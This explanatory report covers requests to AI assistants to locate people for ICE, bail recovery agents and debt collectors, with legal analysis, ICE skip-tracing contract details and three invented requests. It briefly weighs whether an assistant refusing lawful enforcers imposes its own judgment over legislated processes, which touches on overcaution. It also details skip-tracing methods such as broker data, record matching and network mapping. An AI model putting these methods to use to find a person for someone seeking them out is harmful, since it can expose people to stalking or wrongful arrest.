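# Requests to AI assistants to locate people for immigration enforcement, bail recovery and debt collection

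## What is an enforcement request to locate someone?

An enforcement request to locate someone is a request for help finding a person against whom somebody holds a legal claim, based for example on a deportation order, a missed court date or an unpaid bill. In the United States, immigration authorities, bail recovery agents and debt collectors all carry out such searches, usually lawfully, and the people they look for often hope not to be found. In this report, "enforcer" means any of these searchers, and "the person sought" means the person they are trying to find.

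An enforcer can now give part of the work to an AI assistant, a general-purpose model that answers requests and may search the web or use other tools. The enforcer uses the assistant either directly or through an operator, which is a business or agency that builds a product on an AI company's model and sets the model's instructions. The person sought takes no part in the conversation in either case.

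### What each enforcer wants

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is the federal agency that arrests and deports people inside the country. It made more than 491,000 arrests and carried out a record 483,200 deportations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to CBS News' *ICE deportations and arrests hit record high as Trump faces reckoning*. Nearly 475,000 of the arrests were administrative, meaning they were for civil violations rather than crimes.

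ICE searches for people to find a place where its officers can arrest them. The clearest case is a person with a removal order, a formal decision that a noncitizen must leave the country. Immigration judges and certain Homeland Security officials can issue these orders, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *ICE Arrests and Deportations from the U.S. Interior*. A judge's order becomes final when the person does not appeal or loses the appeal, and Illinois Legal Aid Online adds that a judge can also issue a final order against someone who missed the hearing. ICE may then remove the person, and the law generally requires detention in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Non-Detained Docket (NDD)*. Before ICE can deport someone, the home country must agree to take the person back. ICE also pays private firms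 to do some of the searching. In August 2026, it placed $57.1 million of new orders with 14 firms, according to a count relayed by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

A bail recovery agent, or bounty hunter, works for a private business. Courts often require money as a guarantee that a defendant released before trial will come back, and many defendants cannot raise it. A bail bondsman then guarantees the full sum for a nonrefundable fee, usually about 10 percent of the bond, as Sawyer (2022) reports in *All profit, no risk*, a study critical of the industry. If the defendant misses court, the bondsman in principle owes the court the whole amount, though most states first allow some time to produce the defendant. The bondsman then usually signs over his authority to arrest the client to a recovery agent, who earns a percentage of the bond only by bringing the person back, according to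 Nolo, a publisher of legal guides. California's definition of the job, in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, ranges from investigation and surveillance to arrest and surrender at a court, jail or police department.

A debt collector looks for a debtor in order to seek payment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule *§ 1006.10 Acquisition of location information* defines "location information" as a consumer's home and the telephone number there, or the consumer's workplace. The collector can use this information to write, call or sue. A lawsuit requires a good address because someone has to deliver the court papers, and a collector that wins may be able to take part of the debtor's wages. The clearest difference from the other two searches is that none of this puts the debtor in custody.

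Bail recovery and immigration enforcement can overlap. In *New Law Imposes New Requirements for Law Enforcement Agencies*, California's insurance commissioner, Lara (2025), told the state's bail recovery agents that a new law bars them from using their position for immigration enforcement without a judicial warrant or court order. The law also bars them from sharing a bail fugitive's personal details for that purpose.

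### How skip tracing works

People in the trade call this work skip tracing, from "skip", a person who has skipped town. It means finding someone's current home or workplace from records, commercial databases, online traces and sometimes physical observation. Most of it is routine, and some is legally required. A federal student-loan rule, reproduced by FindLaw, applies when an institution has lost touch with a borrower and cannot find them in its own files or a telephone directory. The institution must then either make efforts comparable to commercial skip tracing or refer the account to a skip-tracing firm.

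Every search starts with some data about the person. For its *Study of third-party debt collection operations* (2016), the CFPB asked 58 collection firms what data their clients send them. Fifty firms always received a full name and 40 always received a last known address; the rest received these often. Only 17 always received a Social Security number. Several firms said the phone numbers were frequently wrong or out of date. The firms volunteered, and the CFPB warned that they may not represent the industry, but it is probably typical for collectors to receive plenty of identifying data, some of it out of date. ICE's contractors similarly start with a government case file.

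The next step is matching, which means deciding which records belong to the person sought and which belong to someone else with the same name. The records may be public, such as court and property files, or commercial, from data brokers, companies that collect personal data from many sources and sell it. Social media posts and conversations with relatives or former neighbors can add more information. A date of birth or Social Security number settles many doubtful matches. Without one, the searcher must rely on weaker evidence, such as a shared former address. A mistake in matching affects every later step. Nolo describes a Texas bounty hunter who severely beat a woman after mistaking her for the one being sought.

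A correct match usually turns up several addresses, which the searcher has to rank. One person's records can include an old lease, a parent's house and a place that only receives mail. Recent entries count for more than old ones. Agreement between sources also counts, but less than it seems to if one database copied from the other. The top address is a best guess, though a tidy list can make it look more certain than it is.

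Verification is meant to confirm the guess about where the person is. ICE described how it wanted this done in a *Request for Information (RFI)*, a market-research document sent to possible contractors in autumn 2025. The contractor should use all available technology before anyone goes out, and should consult more than one source. Someone may then visit the person's home, or their workplace only if the home cannot be found. For each visit, the contractor should provide a written account and either time-stamped photographs or an explanation of why photographs were not appropriate. During the search, the contractor may not discuss the nature of the case with anyone else.

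In that document, ICE defined "verify" to cover a contractor's visit whether it confirms the address, rules it out, or yields inconclusive information about where the person is. A report that a contractor has "verified" a location might therefore mean less than an ordinary reader would assume. The document was not a contract, and ICE reserved the right to change its terms, but it is still a good reason to ask what checking was done when a location is described as verified.

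In the last step, the searcher hands over what they found. ICE asked for results within 90 days and floated bonuses for much faster reports, such as those delivered within 48 hours. Besides a new address, the contractor could supply telephone numbers, vehicle and property information, social media details, or anything else that would let the government find the person easily. ICE would then close the case or ask the contractor to deliver documents. A debt collector's tracing staff give an address to whoever writes the letters or files the suit. Bail recovery ends with handing over the defendant, and the same person may do both the finding and the seizing.

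### What an enforcer can ask an assistant to do

Requests to an assistant differ mainly in how much the response would add to what the enforcer already knows about where someone is. Explaining the law adds nothing. For example, a recovery agent may ask how long a state gives a bondsman to produce a defendant, and the answer is the same whoever the defendant is. Drafting a notice of debt or a reminder of a new court date does concern a particular person, but it doesn't help locate them, because the enforcer must already have somewhere to send it.

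It is harder to say whether organizing records the enforcer already holds counts as locating someone. Suppose a recovery agent looking for a woman pastes in forty pages of application forms, call notes and old addresses and asks for a timeline. The assistant adds no new facts, but a good timeline may show that five of the addresses are out of date and that the sixth belongs to a sister she has stayed with twice before. In that case, the assistant has located her by organizing the records. Matching and ranking information is a large part of skip tracing, and an assistant can do both without searching the web.

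Most people would think first of a request to search for an address. The assistant searches the web or a database and gives the enforcer a location they did not have. It may also judge which of several results is right, so its own errors can affect the location it gives.

Finally, an assistant can work through a whole batch of names as a software agent, carrying out many steps with little human attention to each one. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren't solely on the streets*, drawing on an analysis by the American Immigration Council, a nonprofit, reports that ICE's contractors receive as many as 50,000 names each per month and increasingly use AI to process them. Nobody is likely to check 50,000 results individually, and an error rate of just one in a hundred would produce 500 wrong addresses. If the assistant notices something odd about a case, it may have no one to tell.

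### Three requests

Three invented requests give these differences something to attach to.

Request A comes from an employee of a firm under contract to ICE. She gives the assistant a man's name, his date of birth and an address where he no longer lives, says he has a removal order, and asks where he lives now. The contract doesn't necessarily rule out using an assistant. The Intercept (2025) reported that ICE told possible contractors in November 2025 that they were "expected to provide their own internal skip tracing tools", which left the choice largely to them. If the assistant finds the man's current address, ICE can arrest him, probably there or nearby, and detain him for deportation.

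Request B comes from a bail recovery agent looking for a woman who missed court on a $10,000 bond. By Nolo's figures for a bond that size, the bondsman took a $1,000 fee and stands to lose the other $9,000 if she does not come back. The bondsman may hold collateral, such as the title to a car or house, but returning a defendant to court is often quicker and cheaper than selling it. The agent has her bond application, which names relatives, and wants to know where she is staying so he can take her back to jail.

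Request C comes from a debt collector looking for a man who owes $1,800. The collector wants the man's home address or, failing that, his workplace, and has not decided whether to send a letter or sue. Most of the firms that the CFPB interviewed would sue only over balances above a threshold, typically between $500 and $1,000, so a lawsuit is a real possibility. The debt is still modest compared with the typical credit card balance in those interviews, which was $3,000 to $5,000.

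### Why the requests are hard

If request A came from a violent former husband, few people would hesitate over the answer. The difficulty with enforcers is that the law permits what they are trying to do. An assistant that refuses them puts its own judgment, or that of the company that built it, in the way of a process that legislatures and courts have set up. (How far the permission extends, and to which methods, varies a good deal from one enforcer to another.)

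People nevertheless disagree about whether the purposes are just. According to KJZZ's *ICE reports record-high immigration arrests and deportations* (2026), many voters found the deportation effort excessive, while the conservative Oversight Project wants more deportations than the record number ICE reported. CBS News describes polls showing wide support for border security and growing discomfort with enforcement in communities, which suggests that some voters have mixed views and that the disagreement is not only between parties.

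The argument over bail is partly about whether the search is needed. Sawyer writes that most people who miss a court date forgot it or had trouble getting there, and soon turn up on their own. She adds that police return more of the rest than bondsmen do. Sawyer wants to end commercial bail, and Nolo, which also criticizes the industry, rates bounty hunters' performance more highly. But if Sawyer is even roughly right, the woman in request B may well return to court on her own.

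In debt collection, the doubt is often about whether the claim is valid. Collectors told the CFPB that they win 60 to 90 percent of their suits by default, meaning the debtor doesn't contest the case. Some of those debtors surely owe the money, but a default judgment doesn't show which ones, because the court never heard their side.

The assistant does not hear from the person sought either, so he cannot correct a wrong date of birth or mention that the debt is paid, and the enforcer has no particular reason to do it for him. The assistant normally has only the requester's description, not the file. "Has a removal order" could describe a man who fought his case and lost, or one who missed his hearing because the notice went to an old address. The woman in request B may already have a new court date. In request C, the firms in the CFPB's study could check whether a debtor was bankrupt for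 about 20 cents and whether he was dead for about 40, but an assistant given only a name and a balance cannot tell whether anyone ran those checks.

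## What does the law let each enforcer do to find a person?

Enforcers need no special authority to look for someone. Like anyone else in the United States, they may read open court files, search the web or ask a former neighbor where a person went. The law matters more for access to records closed to the general public, what searchers say to get information, and what happens once they reach the person's home. Immigration officers, bail recovery agents and debt collectors have quite different powers in these areas, and immigration officers do not always have the broadest.

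### Immigration arrests

Removal is a civil process, even though it can involve handcuffs and months of detention. In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that deportation is meant to end a continuing violation of immigration law, not to punish a past one, and that various protections of a criminal trial therefore do not apply. For example, immigration judges can usually consider evidence that officers obtained illegally. The Court also held that a judge can never suppress the person himself, or his identity, because the arrest was unlawful, so an unlawful arrest can still end in deportation.

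Because the process is civil, ICE can usually make arrests on an administrative warrant, which an immigration officer signs and no judge reviews. The officer needs probable cause to believe that the person named is removable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Immigration Arrests in the Interior of the United States* (2025). One version of the warrant is for people whose cases are still open, and another, Form I-205, is for people with final removal orders. Only trained immigration officers may carry out these warrants, so the contractor's employee in request A has no power to arrest anyone, but she can search for the man and watch his building from the street.

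An administrative warrant is enough for an arrest in a public place. On the traditional view, it does not let officers enter a home, a hotel room or the non-public part of a workplace without consent. The Fourth Amendment normally requires a judge's warrant for that, unless there is an emergency. This may be part of why ICE wants vehicle information from its contractors as well as addresses, since officers can arrest someone beside their car without needing permission to enter a building.

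ICE can sometimes arrest a person without even an administrative warrant. Away from the border, officers need probable cause to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before they can get a warrant. Several federal judges have ordered ICE to comply with the second condition. Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong did so for Los Angeles and the surrounding counties in September 2026. At least 89 of 113 arrest records analyzed in that case had no individual assessment of flight risk or relied mainly on generic language, according to Mundo Now's *ICE Arrests Face New Legal Challenges in California and Georgia* (2026). A Maryland judge issued a similar order on December 2 (Eslinger, *Judge Curbs ICE's Warrantless Arrests In Maryland*, 2026). The government denies having a policy of mass warrantless arrests.

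Good location data weakens the case for a warrantless arrest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge signals a halt to warrantless immigration arrests in SoCal* (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs argued that agents must consider whether they could find the person later at another identifiable place. If ICE already knows where a man lives and works, it is harder to argue that he will disappear before an officer can get a warrant.

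Other rulings limit where and when ICE can make an arrest. In June 2026, a judge in Northern California barred arrests inside immigration courts nationwide, partly because ICE had not addressed its own earlier concern that such arrests discourage people from attending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge bans ICE from arresting people in immigration courts* (2026). Manríquez's *Judge Rules ICE Cannot Use Admin. Warrants to Detain Immigrants* (2026) reports that in October, a Brooklyn judge held that ICE's ordinary power to arrest someone with an open case begins only when the government files the charging document with an immigration court. That ruling wouldn't help the man in request A, whose case is supposedly over. These are all trial-court decisions, which higher courts may change.

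### The dispute over entering homes

In May 2025, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, authorized officers to enter homes by force with only a Form I-205. The memo became public in January 2026 through Whistleblower Aid's *Anonymous Whistleblower Disclosure* (2026). It applies only to people with final removal orders. Officers must knock, state their identity and purpose, and give the people inside a reasonable chance to respond. They may enter only between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., according to PBS's *Immigration officers claim sweeping power to enter homes without a judge's warrant*. They may not use the form to enter a third party's home. The memo exempts the Central District of California, where a court had ruled against ICE in *Kidd v. Mayorkas* (2024).

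This reversed years of official guidance. As recently as 2023, ICE's handbook for finding fugitives said that neither kind of administrative warrant let officers enter a home, and that they needed consent or a criminal warrant.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, relies mainly on the removal order. Its general counsel, Jimmy Percival, wrote that someone with a final order has "already seen a judge, presented his case, received due process", according to CBS News' *Legal scholars raise concerns about internal ICE policy authorizing entry into homes*. That is wrong about many people. Immigration judges issued hundreds of thousands of removal orders in 2025 against people who had not come to court, according to *New ICE policy allows officers to enter homes without a judge’s warrant* (Williams, 2026). People who did attend saw a Justice Department employee, not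 a member of the independent judiciary. The Supreme Court has repeatedly said that a warrant should come from a "neutral and detached magistrate", and it is hard to see how adding an immigration officer's signature to an immigration judge's order would meet that standard.

DHS's stronger argument is that Congress gave ICE no way to get a judicial warrant in a purely civil case. The Brennan Center's *DHS Warrantless Home Entry Memo’s Fourth Amendment Problem* (2026) replies that Congress may have intended this because it did not want officers entering homes over civil violations.

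Few precedents address whether officers can enter a home with an administrative warrant. In *Abel v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court spoke approvingly of administrative arrests in deportation cases, but Abel, whom agents had arrested in a hotel room, did not challenge the warrant. A federal judge in Texas wrote in 2021 that *Abel* "indicates" that officers can enter a home with an administrative warrant, though the officers in his case had not entered one. DHS also cites a federal appeals court decision about an escaped prisoner, but the judges split five to five on whether the administrative warrant was valid. *Kidd* and a January 2026 ruling in Minnesota support the opposite view. The Minnesota judge held that ICE violated the Fourth Amendment when officers forced their way into the home of Garrison Gibson, a Liberian man. The judge ordered Gibson's release four days after the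 arrest.

Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar, called the DHS position "likely wrong" but "not frivolous", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE authorizes forceful entries to residences based on administrative warrants alone*. Kerr's assessment seems about right. Six former DHS general counsels also publicly rejected the position.

ICE has since stopped using the memo but has not rescinded it. Officers were told verbally in spring 2026 to stop entering homes without judicial warrants, according to a source in Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Agents Told to Use Judicial Warrants for Home Entry* (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Mullin (2026) confirmed on May 8, in a letter to Senator Richard Blumenthal, that he had paused the practice during a review but that ICE had not rescinded the memo. Gibson and five other plaintiffs are suing to have the memo struck down. The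 government cited the pause in asking for three more months to answer, but the judge refused, noting that she could only guess from the secretary's short letter how the pause worked. The government then moved to dismiss the case, and the court had not ruled on the motion by mid-July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Gibson Brown v. Mullin* (2026). The legal reasoning behind the memo remains secret. Gill (2026), who sued for it, reported in *DHS Refuses to Release Email Justifying Warrantless Entry by ICE* that the reasoning is in an email, which DHS released in August with redactions.

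For request A, this dispute affects how useful an address is to the officers. Mullin's letter describes the paused practice as requiring "reason to believe" that the person lived at the address and was there at the time. A skip tracer's report could supply much of the basis for that belief. But if the man is sleeping on his sister's couch, even under the memo officers would need consent, an emergency or a judicial warrant to enter, and they could not tell from a street address alone that the home is hers.

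A person whose home ICE enters illegally may have trouble getting compensation. The Supreme Court has limited damages suits against individual federal officers so much that Kerr thought it might be difficult even to get a ruling on the memo. People can sue the federal government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which has exceptions. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court revived such a claim by a family whose house the FBI had raided by mistake, but sent the case back without deciding whether they should win. Someone in detention can petition a federal court for release, as Gibson did.

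### Bail recovery

A bail recovery agent's authority comes from a private arrangement, and in some states it is broader than ICE's. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1872 decision in *Taylor v. Taintor*. A man named McGuire was charged with theft in Connecticut, released on an $8,000 bond, and went to New York. New York's governor handed him over to Maine, which wanted him for burglary and imprisoned him. His sureties, the people who had guaranteed the bond, argued that they should not have to pay because another state had made it impossible to bring him back.

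They lost. In explaining why, the Court said that sureties may seize the defendant whenever they choose, in person or through an agent, and without a new warrant. They may follow him into another state and, if necessary, "break and enter his house". The Court didn't have to settle any of this to decide who owed the $8,000, but later courts have treated the passage as the standard account of the common law.

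The Court reasoned that bail continues the original imprisonment, with the surety as the jailer. People now more often explain the power by the defendant's consent. She could have stayed in jail, but accepted the surety's right to recapture her in exchange for release. Bail contracts commonly include such a term. But the consent binds only the people who gave it. If the woman in request B is staying with a sister who never signed anything, the sister has not agreed to let a stranger into her home.

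The Fourth Amendment rarely restrains bail recovery agents, because it limits the government and the arrangement is private. In *Ouzts v. Maryland National Insurance Co.* (1974), a federal appeals court held that a bondsman's agents were not acting for the state. Another appeals court reached the opposite result in *Jackson v. Pantazes* (1987), where a police officer had helped a bondsman get into a home. An agent who works alone may therefore face fewer constitutional limits than one who gets help from the police.

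State law now does most of the limiting, and it varies a great deal:

- Kentucky, Oregon, Wisconsin and Illinois do not allow commercial bail. Illinois went further in 2023 and ended cash bail altogether.
- Florida reserves bail recovery for licensed bail agents and does not let freelance bounty hunters operate.
- Texas limits the work to peace officers, licensed investigators and certain security officers. They may not enter a home without the occupants' consent.
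- California requires a license and training. Except in an emergency, the agent must notify local police no more than six hours before attempting an arrest. Forced entry is legal only under the conditions that apply to other arrests.

The rules can change when a search crosses a state line. Under *Taylor*, sureties may follow a defendant into another state, but California, for example, requires an out-of-state bondsman to get a warrant from a local magistrate first. An assistant that relies only on the 1872 case to answer request B could easily tell the agent that something is legal when it is a crime. The laws of the agent's home state, the state where the woman missed court and the state where she is now may all matter.

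Agents who exceed their legal authority face ordinary criminal charges, such as assault or burglary, and lawsuits by the people they hurt. States that license agents can also revoke their licenses.

### Debt collection

Debt collectors have the weakest powers and the most detailed rules. They cannot arrest anyone or enter a home. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA) and the CFPB's Regulation F control what they may say while they search. The Act mainly covers firms that collect consumer debts for someone else. It generally does not cover a bank or hospital that collects its own debts under its own name, although state law may.

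A collector normally may not discuss a debt with anyone except the debtor and a few others, such as the debtor's spouse, the debtor's lawyer and the creditor. Section 1692b of the Act makes a narrow exception for finding the debtor, which would apply if the collector in request C phoned the man's sister to find him.

A debt collector who contacts a debtor's sister to find him must give his own name and say that he is confirming or correcting location information about her brother, meaning his home address, home telephone number or workplace. The exception that allows this contact does not let the collector ask about the brother's car, bank or payday. The collector may not tell her that her brother owes a debt, and he may name his employer only if she expressly asks. The law accepts that she will probably work out that there is a debt if the employer has a name like "Midwest Debt Recovery".

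The collector may normally contact the sister in this way only once. He may try again if she asks him to, or if he reasonably believes that her first answer was wrong or incomplete and that she now has the right information. In *Evankavitch v. Green Tree Servicing* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the collector has to prove that this exception applies. If he writes instead of calling, he cannot use a postcard, and neither the envelope nor the letter may reveal that he collects debts. Once he knows that a lawyer represents the brother on this debt and can find the lawyer's details, he has to contact the lawyer instead of the sister, unless the lawyer fails to respond within a reasonable time.

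Regulation F also limits telephone calls. A collector is presumed to break the law if he calls a person about a particular debt more than seven times in seven days, or within seven days after speaking with that person about it. Either side can try to rebut the presumption. The limit applies to the sister as well as the brother. In her case it matters mostly until she answers, since one conversation usually uses up the one contact the collector is allowed with her. The count is per debt, so someone with three debts could lawfully get many more calls. Letters, emails and texts do not count toward the limit, though a collector can still break the general ban on harassment with them.

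A collector also may not lie to get information about a consumer. Pretending to be a delivery company with a parcel for the brother would be illegal even if the sister never learned about the debt. The rule also covers a message that an assistant drafts and the collector sends.

A collector who gives an assistant the man's name and balance may also violate the FDCPA, which restricts conveying information about a debt to outsiders. The AI company could count as one. In *Hunstein v. Preferred Collection and Management Services*, a panel of a federal appeals court held in 2021 that a collector may have violated the Act by sending debtors' details to a company that printed its letters. The full court threw the case out in 2022 because the debtor had suffered no concrete injury, so it never settled the question. A careful collector would leave the balance out of a request for an address, even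 if sharing it seems harmless, because the assistant can search without it.

A debtor who sues within a year can recover any actual losses, up to $1,000 in additional damages, and lawyer's fees. A third party such as the sister may sometimes have a claim too.

### Access to closed records

Most skip tracing takes place in databases, so the rules on access to records may affect more searches than the rules on entering homes. Under federal law, who can look up whom depends largely on where the record came from, and no single test covers all records.

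The Driver's Privacy Protection Act restricts access to personal information in state motor vehicle records, including home addresses, and lists 14 permitted uses. A government agency may use the records to carry out its functions, and so may a private firm acting on its behalf, which covers the contractor in request A. States can be stricter. New York bars its motor vehicle department from giving records to immigration authorities without a judge's warrant or a court order. A business may use the records to correct information that a customer gave it, if the aim is to recover a debt, prevent fraud or pursue a legal remedy. The Act also permits use in court cases, including to deliver court papers. These provisions fit the debt collector well. They probably cover the bail recovery agent too, since a missed court date leads to a court proceeding over the bond. Someone who obtains a record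 for an improper purpose can owe the person at least $2,500.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets a collector get a person's credit report to collect on a credit account, but not to collect every kind of debt. In *Pintos v. Pacific Creditors Association* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a collector could not pull a woman's credit report over towing charges, because she had never sought credit. Request C omits what the $1,800 is for, which could decide whether the search is legal. The bail recovery agent's position is less clear, because he is trying to find a defendant and not, or not yet, to collect on an account. A credit bureau may give a government agency a person's name, current and former addresses, and current and former employers without the permissible purpose the Act usually requires.

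Much of what skip tracers buy is credit header data, the identifying information at the top of a credit report, which typically includes names, addresses and Social Security numbers. Regulators have long applied looser rules to this data than to the rest of the report. In December 2024, the CFPB proposed to bring it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would have limited its sale to buyers with a permissible purpose. The agency withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

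The law is clearer about bank records. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act makes it a crime to get customer information from a bank by deception, such as by calling and pretending to be the account holder. It is also illegal to ask someone else to get the information, knowing they will use deception. The Act exempts law enforcement agencies acting in their official duties and, under narrow conditions, licensed investigators collecting child support. Ordinary debt collectors and bail recovery agents are not exempt. A separate law forbids using deception to get telephone records.

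Immigration law also lets ICE officers subpoena records without a judge's approval, although they need a court order to enforce a subpoena if the recipient refuses. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a person's past cell phone locations. That case concerned records the government had demanded, and federal agencies have taken the view that they can buy similar data from brokers without a warrant.

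Data brokers face mostly state regulation. California, Vermont, Texas and Oregon require them to register. California's Delete Act goes furthest, letting residents send one deletion request to all registered brokers, who must start processing these requests in August 2026. But the Act exempts data that certain federal laws already cover, including much credit data, and it generally doesn't cover public records. Someone who deletes everything the law allows may still be quite easy to find.

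In Europe, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, even if the data is already public. A debt collector will usually rely on a "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against the interests of the person sought, and an immigration authority will usually rely on its public duties. Anyone who gets a person's data from another source must normally tell that person within a month, though there are exceptions where this would defeat the purpose of the search. The UK also has an exemption for immigration control. The courts found it inadequate in 2021 and again in 2023, and the government then revised it. UK immigration officers can ask a magistrate for a warrant to enter a home and arrest someone, an option ICE says it doesn't have. Commercial bail is rare in Europe, and in England and Wales it is a crime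 to agree to indemnify a person who stands surety for a defendant.

### Powers in the three requests

The table applies US law to the three requests and assumes that each requester's account is true. Some entries could differ in another state or for another kind of debt.

| | Source of authority | Permitted methods | Limits | Remedy for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A: ICE contractor | The man's removal order and the firm's contract with ICE | Public records, broker data, motor vehicle records where the state allows, and observation from public places | The contractor cannot make arrests. ICE officers traditionally need consent, an emergency or a judge's warrant to enter a home, and have paused the contrary practice | Petition for release, suit to block a policy, or claim against the federal government. Damages from individual officers are very hard to get |
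| Request B: bail recovery agent | The bail contract, the common law in *Taylor v. Taintor*, and state law | Public records, the bond file, broker data, interviews and, in most states, arrest | State rules on licenses, police notice and forced entry. No deception to get bank or phone records. Some states ban commercial bail | Criminal charges, a lawsuit for injury or trespass, or loss of a license. A constitutional claim is possible if police took part |
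| Request C: debt collector | The creditor's claim, within the FDCPA and Regulation F | Public records, broker data, motor vehicle records, a credit report if the debt qualifies, and usually one contact with each third party | No arrest or entry. No mention of the debt to third parties, no deception, and a presumptive limit on calls | Lawsuit for actual losses, up to $1,000 more and lawyer's fees, or action by federal or state regulators |

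## How is AI already used to find people for enforcement?

The best public information about AI in this kind of search comes from ICE's skip tracing program, because federal agencies publish much of what they ask contractors to do and what they spend. But these records contain little about the software contractors use or how well it works.

### The ICE program since October 2025

ICE was buying skip tracing services before it announced a program for them. On October 9, 2025, the government added more than $7 million of these services to an older contract with Capgemini Government Solutions, the American subsidiary of a French technology company, according to *How a top French corporation got involved in helping Trump’s ICE target* (Petitjean, 2026).

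The public request for information followed on October 31. ICE asked firms to estimate their costs for an initial 10,000 people, then in steps of 10,000 up to a million. Contractors would confirm or correct each person's address, preferably a home address, and send photographs and documents as proof.

Besides bonuses for fast reports, ICE suggested paying extra for confirming a location on the first attempt, finishing at least 90 percent of a caseload on time, and making few errors. It also listed compliance with "all legal and ethical standards" as a possible reason for a bonus, though the same document already required contractors to obey the law. ICE did not say how large any of the bonuses would be. Those for speed and volume would conflict with the one for accuracy.

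ICE expanded the plan within weeks. It first set aside $180 million, with each contract worth between $250 and $90 million, according to 404 Media's *ICE Plans to Spend $180 Million on Bounty Hunters to Stalk Immigrants*. In a solicitation on November 10, it put the number of cases at about 1.5 million and offered each contractor roughly 50,000 a month. Nine days later it raised the limits, guaranteeing each contractor $7.5 million and allowing each up to $281.25 million. These figures come from *Skip Tracing Services* (2025), a listing on the contract-tracking site HigherGov. ICE also dropped the $180 million cap on the whole program at that time, as Cameron reported in WIRED in *ICE Offers Up to $280 Million to Immigrant-Tracking ‘Bounty Hunter’ Firms*. The guarantee equals $150 a case for one monthly batch of 50,000, though ICE may have arrived at it some other way.

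In December, ICE chose 13 firms from 52 bidders for skip tracing contracts, according to OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards $281M ERO Nationwide Skip Tracing Services IDIQ* (2025). Scripps News reported that the contracts could be worth a combined $1.2 billion over two years. The winners included Capgemini's subsidiary, whose contract has a ceiling of $365.8 million, and Fraud Inc., whose president runs it from an apartment in Texas and could earn more than $25 million.

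ICE has ordered far less work than the contract ceilings allow. By early February 2026, it had ordered $19.0 million, according to HigherGov's *DHS ICE Skip Tracing Services*. It ordered another $57.1 million in August, with each firm's order about three times its first, according to MundoNow's *ICE Immigrant Tracking Contracts Reach $57.1 Million* (2026). That article relies on contracting records that Project Salt Box reviewed. The two rounds total about $76 million, or roughly 6 percent of what the contracts allow. ICE can keep placing orders until December 2027.

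Capgemini's US government subsidiary received the largest August order, $14.5 million, while Capgemini was trying to sell it. In January, Capgemini had told its staff that the subsidiary was not carrying out the December contract because of an appeal. On February 1, it announced that it would sell the subsidiary, after criticism from French ministers (Techzine, *Capgemini sells controversial US government unit*, 2026). In September, it agreed to sell to ITC Federal, an American government contractor (dpa-AFX, *Capgemini To Sell Capgemini Government Solutions*, 2026). Public pressure can push a large company out of this work, but the contract belongs to the subsidiary, so the searches can continue under a new owner.

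### Which terms reached the contracts

The contracts are not public, but published summaries show that ICE kept most of the duties from its October request and changed some other terms.

| Term | Request of October 2025 | Contracts of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Caseload | 10,000 people at first | About 50,000 addresses a month for each contractor |
| Home preferred to workplace | Yes | Yes |
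| Photographs and documents as proof | Yes | Yes |
| Delivering papers to the person | If ICE asks, for an extra fee | Absent from the published summaries |
| Access to ICE's computer systems | Possible | No, according to the final solicitation. ICE sends case files instead |
| Basic payment | Open to suggestions | Fixed price |
| Bonuses | For speed, volume, first-attempt success and few errors | Speed and accuracy bonuses in the solicitation, but final terms unpublished |

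In the November filings, ICE planned to pay a fixed price per case plus bonuses for speed and accuracy, and it expected firms to propose their own rates, according to Cameron. Later news reports often state as fact that the contracts pay more for each person found. The best evidence for this is that Fraud Inc.'s president told Scripps News he wanted to find as many people as possible to take advantage of the bonuses. HigherGov lists Capgemini's contract as "performance based", which in federal purchasing means only that the contract specifies results instead of methods. Some bonuses probably survived in the final contracts, but their size is unknown, as is whether contractors lose money for wrong addresses.

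The $7.5 million guarantee may have been dropped or reduced, since Capgemini's first order was for $4.8 million and another contractor, Constellation, started with $767,468.75. The smallest firms also seem unlikely to have received 50,000 cases a month. EnProVera's first order was for $34,552, which works out to 69 cents a name for one monthly batch and would hardly cover a trip to photograph a house.

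In one project, a contractor recruited former police and military officers, some through LinkedIn, to track immigrants in person and confirm where they lived, at $300 per address, according to 404 Media's *Contractor Recruiting People on LinkedIn to Physically Track Immigrants for ICE*. The Intercept reported that ICE told prospective contractors they could subcontract as they saw fit and that it would not give their staff credentials identifying them as government agents. The person photographing a house may therefore be several steps removed from ICE.

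### What AI adds to a search

Spending ten minutes on each of 50,000 names would take more than 8,000 hours, or about a month of full-time work for 50 people. Software can reduce that time, and ICE encouraged contractors to use it. The agency asked for both automated and manual tracing and let contractors recommend off-the-shelf products, according to GovConWire.

The most established use of software is matching records, which data brokers were automating long before chatbots existed. It can also map a person's network by linking people who have shared an address or telephone number. If a man's own records stop in March, the program can flag his sister's apartment as the next place to look.

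Language models add the ability to read material that doesn't fit neatly into a database. An AI agent could read the case file, choose which sources to search, notice that a cousin's post mentions a new job in another town, and search there. A human investigator can do this too, but not for thousands of people at once.

AI Solutions 87 has advertised such agents more openly than any other ICE contractor. ICE has paid it hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents*. The work is for Enforcement and Removal Operations, the ICE branch that arrests and deports people. The company's listed address is a single-family home in Wisconsin. It was also among the winners in December, with a contract that could bring in more than $48 million.

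The company says on its website that its agents "deliver rapid acceleration in finding persons of interest and mapping their entire network." The payments and their purpose are well documented, but the acceleration is the vendor's claim. ICE has not disclosed how the software works or which data it uses, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s contracting trail shows the rise of automated immigration enforcement*.

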